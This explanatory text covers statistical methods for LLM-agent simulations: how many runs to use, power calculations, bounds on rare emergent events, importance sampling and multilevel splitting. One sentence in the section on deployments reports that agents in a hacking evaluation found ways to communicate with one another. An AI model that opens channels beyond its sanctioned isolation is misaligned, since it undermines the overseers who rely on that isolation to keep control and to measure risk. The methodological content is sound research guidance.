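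Tasks are the equivalent of seeds here. Many of the benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, and adding any number of tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Spreading the tasks over more varied benchmarks helped much more. For the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.75 with nine benchmarks, compared with 0.44 with one.

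The seed component is sometimes large. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a study of voice assistants, results on all nine measures varied more between repeated trials of the same scenario than between scenarios. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences among a model's answers to the same prompt accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance. Researchers therefore have to measure the components in their own experiments.

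To do that, she needs at least two runs of some scenarios. With r runs per scenario, the expected variance of the scenario averages is σ²(scenario) + σ²(seed)/r. She estimates σ²(seed) from the differences between runs of the same scenario, divides it by r and subtracts the result from the observed variance of the scenario averages. With one run per scenario, she can't separate the two, so chance differences between runs look like differences between scenarios. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how much a model's accuracy depends on prompt wording, describes its figure for wording as an upper bound for a similar reason. In the invented example, 15 scenarios with two runs each would have a standard error of 2.8 points for this kind of situation, only slightly worse than 2.3.

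### Choosing what to redraw

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) lists about ten design choices behind a typical simulation, including the personas, the memory system and the order of events, and calls testing every combination infeasible. Even six choices with three options each make 729 configurations, which would take 21,870 runs at 30 runs per configuration.

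A researcher can instead draw the options at random for each run. If she draws the persona format, wording, network and other settings separately for each of 60 runs, the differences between runs include the effects of these choices, and the ordinary standard error for 60 runs accounts for them. The conclusion then applies to the whole set of options she drew from. She won't learn much about the effect of any single option, but she can separately test one she suspects of affecting the results.

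Ye and colleagues suggest first varying the choices closest to the claimed explanation. To test a claim that cooperation is a stable result of the agents' incentives, they would vary the persona and the description of the game before the layout of the agents' memory. They also separate choices that are part of the subject from choices that shouldn't matter. An echo chamber that forms only in homophilous networks is a finding about echo chambers, and the researcher should say which networks she means. But bullet points in the prompt shouldn't matter, so if they change whether the agents cooperate, her result depends on how she wrote the prompt.

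In either case, she should report a large difference, not just the average. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 98.2% with one format and 23.0% with the other, so the average of about 61% doesn't describe its behavior with either format.

Models are the hardest component to sample. The last column of the table treats the five models as a random draw from all language models, but researchers usually pick well-known ones, which may share training data and methods. The standard error of 6.5 points is therefore probably too small, and five models give only a rough estimate of how much models differ. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the model as a fixed choice and recommends reporting how the result changes with that choice alongside the main estimate. A researcher who follows this advice would report a separate result for each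 model and claim only that the effect appeared in, say, four of the five she tested.

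## Choosing the number of runs to compare conditions

The researcher with the common fund wants to repeat her experiment with several populations per condition and has to decide how many. With too few, she will probably miss the reminder's effect even if it is real. The probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size is called its power. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. Seri and Secchi, in *How Many Times Should One Run a Computational Simulation?*, recommend choosing the number of simulation runs to reach a target power.

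Large differences are easier to detect than small ones, so she first has to choose the smallest difference she would care about, δ. This choice requires judgement about the subject and can't be derived from a statistical formula.

### From a smallest difference to a number of runs

Suppose each condition has k runs of m agents. The outcome has variance σ_b² between runs and σ_w² between agents within a run. If the total variance is σ² and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is ρ, then σ_b² = ρσ² and σ_w² = (1 − ρ)σ². Calculating the number of runs takes four steps.

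1. The average of one run has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m.
2. The difference between two conditions, each averaged over k runs, has variance 2(σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/k. Its square root is the standard error.
3. The test reports an effect if the observed difference exceeds z_α/2 standard errors, which is 1.96 at the 5% level.
4. If the true difference is δ, the observed differences scatter around δ. For 80% of them to pass the threshold, δ has to lie z_β = 0.84 standard errors above it, so δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

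Squaring both sides of the last equation and solving for k gives

k ≈ 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²(σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/δ².

For 5% significance and 80% power, 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² is 15.7. This example assumes a total variance of 1, an ICC of 0.1 and a δ of 0.5, which is half the standard deviation of a single agent's outcome. With 10 agents per run, the variance of a run's average is 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19, so k is 15.7 × 0.19/0.25, or about 12 runs per condition. With 100 agents per run, k is about 7, which is five fewer runs per condition, but the number of agents per condition rises from 120 to 700. Adding more agents per run doesn't reduce the number of runs further, because even with unlimited agents k is 6.3, which rounds up to 7.

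These figures are slightly too low, because the formula assumes that she knows the variance of the run averages. She has to estimate it from the same few runs, so she needs a t-test, which has a higher threshold (2.14 standard errors instead of 1.96 with eight runs per condition). Adding z²_{α/2}/4 to k usually makes up for this, which means about one extra run per condition at the 5% level and nearly two at the 1% level. The three answers become 13, 8 and 8.

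The next table gives the corrected number of runs per condition for the same δ and other ICCs.

| ICC | 10 agents per run | 100 agents per run | Unlimited agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 58 | 58 |

When a population settles on a shared convention, the ICC is close to 1, and adding agents to each run barely reduces the number of runs needed.

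In the common-fund experiment, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so a δ of half a standard deviation is 25 percentage points. With 50 agents per population and an ICC of 0.1, the researcher needs nine populations per condition to detect this difference. To detect a difference of 10 points, she needs 48, because the required number grows with the square of 1/δ.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* contains a similar table for coding agents that work alone, where one run is a pass through 500 programming tasks. Success rates typically vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, for which the table gives 9 runs per agent to detect an improvement of 2 points and 36 to detect 1 point. But the table omits the small-sample correction, and for large differences it gives a single run per agent, which is not enough to estimate a variance. Its two-run entries are also too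 low. For an improvement of 2 points and a standard deviation of 0.7, an ordinary t-test on two runs per agent has a power of about 36%, not 80%. Such small numbers of runs are enough only if the researcher already knows the standard deviation from earlier runs.

### Agents or runs

Medical researchers face the same choice between more groups and larger groups when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. If an extra group costs c_run before anyone in it takes part, and each member costs a further c_agent, one condition costs k(c_run + m·c_agent). For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when

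m = √[(c_run/c_agent)(1 − ρ)/ρ].

If opening a clinic costs 25 times as much as recruiting a patient and the ICC (ρ) is 0.1, the best number is √(25 × 9) = 15 patients per clinic. If the ICC is higher, it is better to use more clinics with fewer patients in each.

The formula assumes that ρ and the treatment effect don't depend on m. That is reasonable for a clinic, where the doctors behave much the same whether a trial enrols 15 of their patients or 30. But changing the number of interacting agents often changes their behaviour, as Flint and colleagues found in their naming games. With language models, starting another run may cost no more than adding one agent. For an ICC of 0.1, the formula would then recommend populations of three, which can't show how fifty agents behave. The cost per agent isn't constant either. If every agent reads every message, doubling the population roughly quadruples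 the text the models read.

So the research question usually has to determine the population size, and the budget then determines the number of runs. The formula is still useful when measuring an agent is expensive, because m can be the number of agents a researcher measures in a population of fixed size. Suppose running a population of 200 agents costs $50, and having someone read and code one agent's transcript costs $2. With an ICC of 0.1, she should have 15 randomly chosen transcripts coded from each run and spend the rest of the money on more runs.

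### The smallest p-value a few runs can give

With very few runs, some tests can't give a significant result, however large the effect is. An exact permutation test compares the observed difference with the difference under every possible division of the runs into two groups. With three runs per condition, there are 20 such divisions. Even if all three runs with the reminder do better than all three without it, swapping the two groups gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

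| Runs per condition | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

Zheng and colleagues tested five additional models with three runs per condition, too few for any single model to reach the 5% level on this test within one scenario. If a researcher tests ten outcomes and divides the 5% equally among them, each outcome needs a p-value below 0.005, which is possible only with six or more runs per condition.

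A t-test has no such minimum, but it relies on the run averages being roughly normally distributed. Three runs per condition are too few to check this, and populations that settle on one of two conventions produce averages near 0 or 1, with few in between.

### Pairing runs by starting state

A researcher can sometimes reduce the number of runs by giving both conditions the same starting states. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Energy Society*, which simulates an economy of five language-model agents. Each agent spends energy on every token it writes and earns energy by answering exam questions. An agent that runs out shuts down until another agent donates some. The instructions tell agents to maximise either their own energy (the competitive condition) or the group's total (the cooperative condition). Hansen and colleagues used the same five random seeds in every condition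 so that none got an easier selection of questions.

If the outcomes of two runs with the same starting state have correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − r) times the variance of one run's average. The required number of pairs is therefore (1 − r) times the number of runs per condition in the unpaired formula, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs.

With interacting agents, r may be much lower than she expects. The seeds in the Energy Society fix the jobs but not the words the models write, and in a path-dependent process two runs that start alike can soon diverge. Pairing also needs a higher r to help when there are few runs. Five pairs give only five differences for estimating the variance, so the t-test threshold rises from 2.31 standard errors to 2.78, and pairing narrows the confidence interval only if r is above about 0.3. With 20 pairs, r only has to exceed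 about 0.07.

Pairing the runs also raises the smallest possible exact p-value, because a paired permutation test swaps the two condition labels only within a pair. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, compared with 0.008 if the same ten runs were unpaired. A two-sided result below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

To benefit from pairing, she has to analyse and report the difference within each pair. Hansen and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation for each condition separately, and a reader can't calculate r from those.

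### Estimating the variance from pilot runs

The formula for k requires the variance of the run averages, which the experimenter often has to estimate from a few pilot runs, and such estimates are poor. If she runs one configuration five times and the averages are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true variance extends from 0.36 to 8.3 times her estimate. The required number of runs is proportional to the variance, so if she calculates 12 runs per condition from the pilot, the correct number could be from 4 to 99. With ten pilot runs, the interval narrows to 0.47 to 3.3 times the estimate.

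A variance estimated from five runs is also too low about 59% of the time, which leads to an experiment that is too small. To have an 80% chance of planning enough runs, she should multiply the variance estimate by 2.4 after five pilot runs, or by 1.7 after ten. More agents per pilot run would not help much, because she needs information about how runs differ.

She shouldn't take δ from the pilot. With five runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 times the standard deviation of the run averages, so a pilot can easily show a large difference where there is none. The problem is worse if she tries many versions of the prompt and continues with the one that looked best. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and she runs each three times. The best-looking one will on average score about 1.1 standard deviations above its true mean. With 30 runs each, the excess falls to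 about 0.3 standard deviations.

Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, faced this problem when searching for the best configurations of a simulated crowd of about 12,000 people leaving a graduation ceremony. They point out that the estimate of what a model can achieve is too pessimistic when few configurations are tried, because a better one may remain undiscovered, and too optimistic when each configuration is run with few seeds, because the ones that look best were partly lucky. They recommend reporting the number of configurations and the number of seeds. A researcher who selects a configuration this way should run it again with new seeds and estimate its performance from those runs alone.

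### When to stop

Testing after every few runs and stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 raises the false positive rate above 5%, because each test is another chance for a false positive. If the conditions do not differ and a researcher tests after each fifth of the planned runs, she will find a significant difference at some point about 14% of the time. With ten equally spaced tests, the rate is about 19%.

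The simplest way to avoid raising the false-positive rate through repeated testing is to fix the number of runs beforehand and test once. If runs are expensive, a researcher can plan five equally spaced tests and stop when one gives a p-value below about 0.016, which keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. The plan should also cover runs that crash or exceed their time limit. If populations whose agents quarrel produce longer conversations and crash more often, discarding the crashed runs makes the condition look more harmonious than it is.

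She can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, automated this with the program MultiVeStA, which repeats a simulation until the confidence interval is as narrow as the user requested. They warn that too few simulations and arbitrary stopping criteria can make results unreliable. Unlike stopping for significance, stopping for precision doesn't favour large differences. It can still make the intervals slightly too narrow, because the program is more likely to stop when it underestimates the variance. The rule should therefore include a minimum number of runs.

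Blando and colleagues applied the program to a classic model of segregation, in which agents of two colours occupy a grid and move if too few of their neighbours share their colour. In a second version, a language model classified the neighbours for one of the agents. They estimated the share of agents content with their neighbours at each of 60 steps and required a 95% interval no wider than 0.1 for each estimate. Both versions needed only 20 runs, which took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds (about two and a half hours) with it.

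The two versions did not differ significantly at any step, and Blando and colleagues conclude that adding the language model left the dynamics unchanged. The test was not very demanding, because an interval of the permitted width could hide a change of several percentage points. One of the roughly 320 agents on the grid, or 0.3%, had a language model, so it could have caused a larger change only through a large knock-on effect on other agents.

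The precision an experimenter asks for should depend on δ, the difference between conditions she wants to detect. For 80% power at the 5% level, δ must be 2.80 standard errors, while the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. She should therefore keep adding runs until the interval for the difference extends no more than 1.96/2.80, or 0.7, of δ to either side. If δ is 10 percentage points, the interval should extend no more than 7 points to either side.

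### Run counts in published studies

Researchers often choose the number of runs without such calculations. Secchi and Seri (2016), in *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models*, reviewed simulation studies in management journals and other outlets for organisational research. Most had too little power, and some had too much. Secchi and Seri recommend a power of 95% instead of the usual 80%, which requires about 1.7 times as many runs. In the example with 10 agents per run, this raises the number of runs per condition from 13 to 21.

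*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* reports a power analysis, which is rare among studies with language-model agents. It compares 30 simulated months of a technology forum with 30 separate 30-day windows from the real forum, a section of the website Voat. At the 1% significance level, this design has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.91 standard deviations. For new discussions, that is a difference of about 96 per month, or 17% of the real forum's average of 569.

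The study's main table marks an outcome as matching if the 99% confidence intervals for the simulation and the forum overlap. They overlap for daily active users, which averaged 37.3 in the simulation and 32.7 on the forum. The 99% interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.4 to 9.6 users. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with a simulation that has nearly 30% too many daily users. According to the study, overlapping intervals should be treated cautiously, as approximate agreement at this number of runs. The study also lists a power for each outcome, such as 47% for daily users, calculated from the observed difference. Power calculated this way adds no information beyond the p-value, because a non-significant difference always comes with low observed power. The detectable difference of 0.91 is more useful because it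 depends only on the design.

Increasing the number of simulated runs from 30 to 3,000 would have reduced the standard error of the difference between the simulated and real forums only from 48.7 comments to 48.0. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the real forum, because the number of comments had a standard deviation of 263 between real windows and 46 between simulated runs. The real windows also all come from one forum's history, so they may be less independent than 30 separate forums would be.

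In the Energy Society, each condition has five runs, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two standard deviations at the 5% level. Whether five runs can detect a given difference in how long agents survive therefore depends on how much survival varies between runs. Qwen3.5-9B stayed active for an average of 5.2 of the 30 rounds in the competitive condition and 10.4 in the cooperative one, and Qwen3-8B for 14.0 and 19.2, a difference of 5.2 rounds for both models. For Qwen3.5-9B, whose survival varied little between runs, an unpaired t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.001. For Qwen3-8B, the p-value is about 0.3, because its survival in the competitive condition had a standard deviation of 9.5 rounds. Detecting a 5.2-round difference for that model would take about 30 runs per condition.

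Some effects were large enough to detect with five runs. When Hansen and colleagues removed the phase in which agents recommend actions to each other, the number of times several agents attempted the same job rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run in the competitive condition and from 8.6 to 21.4 in the cooperative one. The same kind of t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the competitive condition and below 0.001 for the cooperative one.

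Detecting a difference between two such effects takes four times as many runs as detecting a single effect of the same size equally reliably. The comparison involves four groups of runs instead of two, and each group must be twice as large. Hansen and colleagues observe that the counts in the two conditions were much more similar in experiments where fewer agents shut down. In the experiment without discussion, for example, the gap between conditions was −0.4, compared with 4.2 in the original experiment. But this change combines the chance variation of four sets of runs and is only about 1.5 times its standard error. They acknowledge that five seeds give weak statistical power and that readers should interpret small differences cautiously.

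Simulations without language models, or with stored probabilities in place of live ones, can detect differences too small to matter. If each run takes little computation, a researcher can easily do 10,000 per condition. In the common-fund example with 50 agents and an ICC of 0.1, she would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 percentage points. Almost any change to a simulation's rules has some effect that small, so she learns very little from a significant result. She should compare the confidence interval with the δ she chose at the start. If the reminder raises payments by 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.3, the effect is statistically significant (p = 0.001) but far below the 10 points she cares about. The large number of runs lets her rule out a 10-point effect.

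## Choosing the number of runs to detect or rule out a rare emergent event

Every run of the common-fund experiment produces an average payment, so even a few runs provide some information about averages. An emergent event, such as a convention, a collapse or a coordinated action, happens to or through the population as a whole. These events are harder to study because each run either contains one or doesn't. If the fund collapses in 1% of runs, a set of 30 runs has a 74% chance of containing no collapse.

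### Defining the event before the first run

The researcher needs a rule for deciding whether the event occurred in each run. For example, she might record a collapse if fewer than 5 of the 50 agents pay into the fund in at least one of the first 100 rounds. A run in which the fund collapses, recovers and collapses again still counts once. The rule specifies the number of agents and rounds because the probability of a collapse can depend on both.

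The experimenter has to define what counts as the event before she sees any runs. Thirty long runs will almost always contain something strange. If she defines the event to fit it, she is certain to find at least one event, whatever its true rate.

The rate can also depend heavily on how strict the rule is, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions of a failed answer. The strictest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds answers that should have been refusals, and the broadest also adds gibberish. The researcher could likewise report both collapses that last one round and collapses that last ten, if she plans both counts in advance.

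If a language model judges from the logs whether the event occurred, its false alarms can outnumber the real events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) lists such judges as a possible source of error in its estimates. Suppose a collapse occurs in 0.1% of runs and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 10,000 runs, the researcher can expect about 10 real collapses and 100 false alarms, so she should read every flagged run herself. She should also test the judge on runs she knows contain the event, to find out how often it misses one.

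### Seeing the event at least once

If an event occurs in each run with probability p, the probability that it occurs in none of k independent runs is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once, the researcher needs (1 − p)ᵏ to be at most 0.05, so k ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). With p = 1%, this is 298.1, so she needs 299 runs. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, she needs roughly 3/p runs for a rare event.

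| Probability per run | Runs for a 50% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

With language models, this many runs can take prohibitively long. Blando and colleagues' segregation model took about 446 seconds per run with a language model, so 299 runs would take 37 hours. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports ten runs of a 50-agent world, which took 700 hours in total. At that rate, 299 runs would take nearly two and a half years if done one after another.

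Most measurements in that study were stable across the ten runs. This is good evidence about typical behaviour, but an event that occurs in 1% of runs would have had only a 10% chance of appearing in any of them.

### What a set of runs without the event rules out

Suppose the researcher does k runs and sees no collapse. The true rate could still be above zero, but if it were high, a set of runs without any collapses would be unlikely. The usual upper bound is the rate at which such a set would have a probability of exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)ᵏ = 0.05 for p gives

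p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Runs without the event | 95% upper bound on its rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If an event occurs in none of k independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its probability is roughly 3/k. This is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced it to medical readers in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, but only with more than 30 patients. With 10 runs, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

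Statistics programs may give a higher figure. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that its program's 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end. With no events, nothing lies below the interval, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence. For 10 runs, that limit is 31%.

Counting agents instead of runs makes the upper bound on the probability of a collapse far too low. If the researcher sees no collapse in 10 runs of 1,000 agents and treats the agents as 10,000 trials, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03%. But a collapse happens to a whole population, so she has only 10 trials, and the correct bound is 26%, more than 800 times as high.

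Many published experiments have too few runs to show much about rare events. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) has three runs per model in each condition, and Hansen and colleagues ran five per condition in the Energy Society. A few runs can be enough to detect a pattern that appears in almost every run. But an event that never occurred in five runs of one condition could still occur in up to 45% of runs under that condition (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

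An event may also be absent because the set-up suppresses it. In the donation games in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), nearly all agents gave in every round but the last, and changing the payoffs made no difference across twelve versions of the prompt. A thousand such games without a breakdown in giving would support a low upper bound on the probability of a breakdown in that configuration, but would not show that the payoffs keep agents generous, since the agents seem to ignore them.

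Treating an upper bound as an estimate can mislead. Suppose one configuration had no collapses in 10 runs and another had 2 in 100. Comparing the first one's bound of 26% with the second one's observed rate of 2% would make the first look far more dangerous, when the researcher has merely tested it less. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying bounds also compounds their pessimism. Suppose a disaster requires two independent failures, and a researcher tests for each in a separate set of 30 runs and sees neither. Each failure rate has an upper bound of 9.5%, but if both rates were that high, the chance of seeing neither failure would be 0.25%, not 5%.

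Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend a Bayesian analysis for such calculations. The researcher states how plausible she considers each possible rate (the prior), updates this with the data, and uses the whole resulting distribution in later calculations. The choice of prior matters a great deal when no events have been observed. After 10 runs without a collapse, a uniform prior gives an average rate of 8.3%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common "noninformative" choice, gives 4.5%. Winkler and colleagues therefore favour priors based on actual knowledge, though researchers may have little of it for a new kind of agent population.

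### Intervals when a few runs contain the event

If one of 30 runs ends in collapse, the estimated rate is 3.3%. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −3.1% to 9.8%, which includes impossible values. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using exact probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which the probability of one collapse or fewer is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the probability of one or more is 2.5%. Here, the interval runs from 0.08% to 17%.

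Three collapses in 300 runs give a lower estimate of 1% and a much narrower interval, 0.2% to 2.9%. The upper limit is still about 14 times the lower one because relative precision depends mostly on the number of events, and there are only three.

The researcher should not stop at the first collapse and estimate the rate as one divided by the number of runs. This overestimates the rate on average, because the collapse sometimes comes early by luck and makes the estimate very high. If the true rate is 1%, these estimates average 4.7%.

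### Comparing two rare rates

Testing whether a reminder changes the rate of collapse takes many more runs than testing whether it changes the average payment. A run that contains the event with probability p has variance p(1 − p) when scored as 0 or 1. Putting this into the formula for comparing averages, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, gives

k ≈ 7.85[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

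For rates of 1% and 5%, k is 7.85 × 0.0574/0.0016, or about 280 runs per condition. That many runs would produce, on average, about 3 collapses at the 1% rate and 14 at the 5% rate. Fisher's exact test, which is safer for such small counts, requires about 330 runs per condition. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 runs per condition, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.5% takes about 2,900.

With few runs, only a large difference between conditions can be statistically significant. If each condition has ten runs and one condition has no collapses, the other needs at least five for a two-sided p-value below 0.05 on Fisher's exact test. Three collapses would give a p-value of 0.21.

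### From runs to deployments

Someone who plans to deploy a population of agents many times cares less about the event's rate per run, p, than about the chance that it will ever happen. If N deployments are independent and match the test runs in every relevant way, the expected number of events is Np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

After 299 runs without a collapse, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of collapse is 1% per run. At that rate, 100 deployments would have a 63% chance of at least one collapse, so the 299 runs can't rule out that risk. To be 95% confident that the chance of any collapse across all planned deployments is below 5%, the researcher needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or about 58.4, runs without a collapse per deployment. For 100 deployments, that is about 5,840 runs.

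Applying the estimate to deployments longer than the test runs requires a further assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the risk of collapse is the same in every round and is 1% per 100 rounds, it is 9.6% over 1,000 rounds. But the risk may fall once agents have settled into a habit, or rise as they accumulate memories of past quarrels. If a collapse takes at least 150 rounds to develop, it will not appear in 100-round runs, however many are done.

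There is no general formula for larger deployments either, because adding agents can make an outcome more or less likely, as it did in the naming games of Flint and colleagues. Adding agents can also change the kinds of failure that occur. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed attempts by groups of agents and found that groups of seven had disproportionately many contributions with little content and failures to recover from an unknown state.

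The calculation doesn't hold if deployments are connected, even if each one's risk stays at 1%. Suppose 100 deployments depend on one news feed, and a false story with a 1% chance of appearing would make all of them collapse. The expected number of collapses is still one, but there is a 1% chance of a hundred at once instead of the 63% chance of at least one that independent deployments would have. If the deployments can also exchange messages, they become one larger population, so the rate from isolated runs no longer applies. This can happen by accident, as in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's hacking evaluation found ways to communicate.

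### Importance sampling

When thousands of full runs are impractical, a researcher can sometimes get an estimate from fewer by making another assumption. In importance sampling, she changes the probabilities of things that lead to the event so that it happens more often, then weights each run to correct for the change.

Suppose 1% of populations start with a persuasive miser among their randomly drawn personas, and a researcher deliberately puts a miser into half of her 100 runs. She weights each of those 50 runs by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each of the others by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 10 of the runs with a miser collapse and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.02/100, or 0.2%. With ordinary sampling, she would need about 5,000 runs to see 10 collapses.

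This works well only if she has identified the main causes of collapse. Suppose 0.1% of populations without a miser also collapse, which raises the true rate to 0.3%. Her 50 runs without a miser have only a 5% chance of including such a collapse. If they include none, her estimate will usually be too low, but a single collapse would add 1.98 percentage points and make it far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate break down even when the altered sampling produces many more events.

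With language models, researchers can also sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* requires building such a model. Researchers then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This weight is the product of the same ratio computed for each token.

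A single answer may have a few hundred tokens, but a run with many agents can have millions. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 10,000 tokens, the logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of 10. Weights would routinely differ by a factor of about 22,000, so a few runs would determine the estimate. Changing one event at the start, such as the draw of personas, avoids this because the weight contains only one ratio.

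### Multilevel splitting

Splitting does not change the probabilities, but puts more of the budget into runs already heading towards the event. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes a simple version for simulated communication networks. For the common fund, the researcher could measure progress by the number of paying agents and choose three levels: fewer than 30, fewer than 15, and fewer than 5, which is a collapse.

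1. She starts 100 new populations. In 20 of them, the number of payers falls below 30 at some point, and she saves the complete state at that moment.
2. She starts 100 continuations from randomly chosen states among those 20. In 10 of them, the number falls below 15 before round 100, and she saves those states.
3. She starts 100 continuations from the 10 new states. Five of them collapse before round 100.

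A population with fewer than 5 payers also has fewer than 15 and fewer than 30. The probability of collapse is therefore the product of the three conditional probabilities, which she estimates as 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. She has used 300 runs, 200 of them partial. With 300 ordinary runs, she would have a 74% chance of seeing no collapse.

If all the continuations were independent, the standard error would be about 57% of the estimate, and ordinary simulation would need about 3,100 runs to match that precision. But continuations from the same state share a history, so the real error is larger. All five collapses may descend from one of the original 100 populations, in which case she has only one independent observation of a population approaching collapse. *Bringing statistics to storylines* (2024), which applies splitting to extreme weather, stops the algorithm early if all the active simulations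 descend from the same ancestor.

To get a trustworthy standard error, the researcher can repeat the whole procedure, say ten times from new starting populations, and treat each estimate as one observation. If no continuation reaches the last level, the estimate is zero. She can't then apply the rule of three to the 100 final continuations, because they are not 100 new runs.

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that with too few levels most runs fail to reach the target, while too many slow the procedure down. Some methods choose the levels during the simulation. The method in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) discards the simulated drives that are furthest from breaking a traffic rule, copies the others up to the moment they passed the current threshold, and simulates the rest of each copy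 afresh.

Splitting helps only if progress toward the event is gradual enough to measure. If one message can persuade 45 agents to stop paying in the same round, a population about to collapse looks like a healthy one, and the procedure doesn't give it extra continuations. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) reports a related difficulty with heavy rain and extreme temperatures, where the copies don't have enough time to diverge if the event is too short.

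*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that also keeps some of the less promising simulations. For the fund, it would start with 100 populations, each with a weight of 0.01. Suppose that after 20 rounds 95 look healthy and 5 are declining. The method reallocates the runs so that there are 50 of each. The healthy ones share a total weight of 0.95, or 0.019 each, and the declining ones share 0.05, or 0.001 each. If 10 of the declining populations later collapse and none of the healthy ones do, the estimated probability of collapse is 10 × 0.001, or 1%.

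Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions of the procedure, whatever measure of progress the researcher uses. But with a poor measure, most estimates may be too low and a few much too high, since one unexpected collapse among the healthy populations would add 1.9 percentage points to the estimate. An advantage over importance sampling is that she can use the same runs to estimate the rate under another definition of the event.

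Liu and colleagues tested the method on single answers from one model to a fixed prompt, using partly written answers in place of populations. Using it for interacting agents would mean copying the whole population's state at every checkpoint. Most work on rare events in interacting populations has used much simpler agents. *Conditional-path Monte Carlo for rare stochastic dynamics on networks* (2026) studies infections spreading between the nodes of a network and warns that splitting can leave too few distinct histories when the network is large and varied. Populations of language-model agents vary more and take more resources to copy, so they could easily have the same problem.

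### Branching from saved states

Splitting requires the researcher to stop a population and restart it exactly where it was, so the saved state must include more than the conversation. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) also includes the state of the environment and of the running program, such as its random number streams and open connections. *WhatIf* (2026), a system for simulating crowds of language-model agents, saves positions, messages, prompt histories and other internal data after every round, so that a user can return to an earlier round and continue differently from there.

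Each branch needs new random numbers, or a fully seeded simulation will produce the same ending every time. The researcher should also compare some restored runs with uninterrupted ones, because a missing piece of state could change the rate of collapse without causing an error message.

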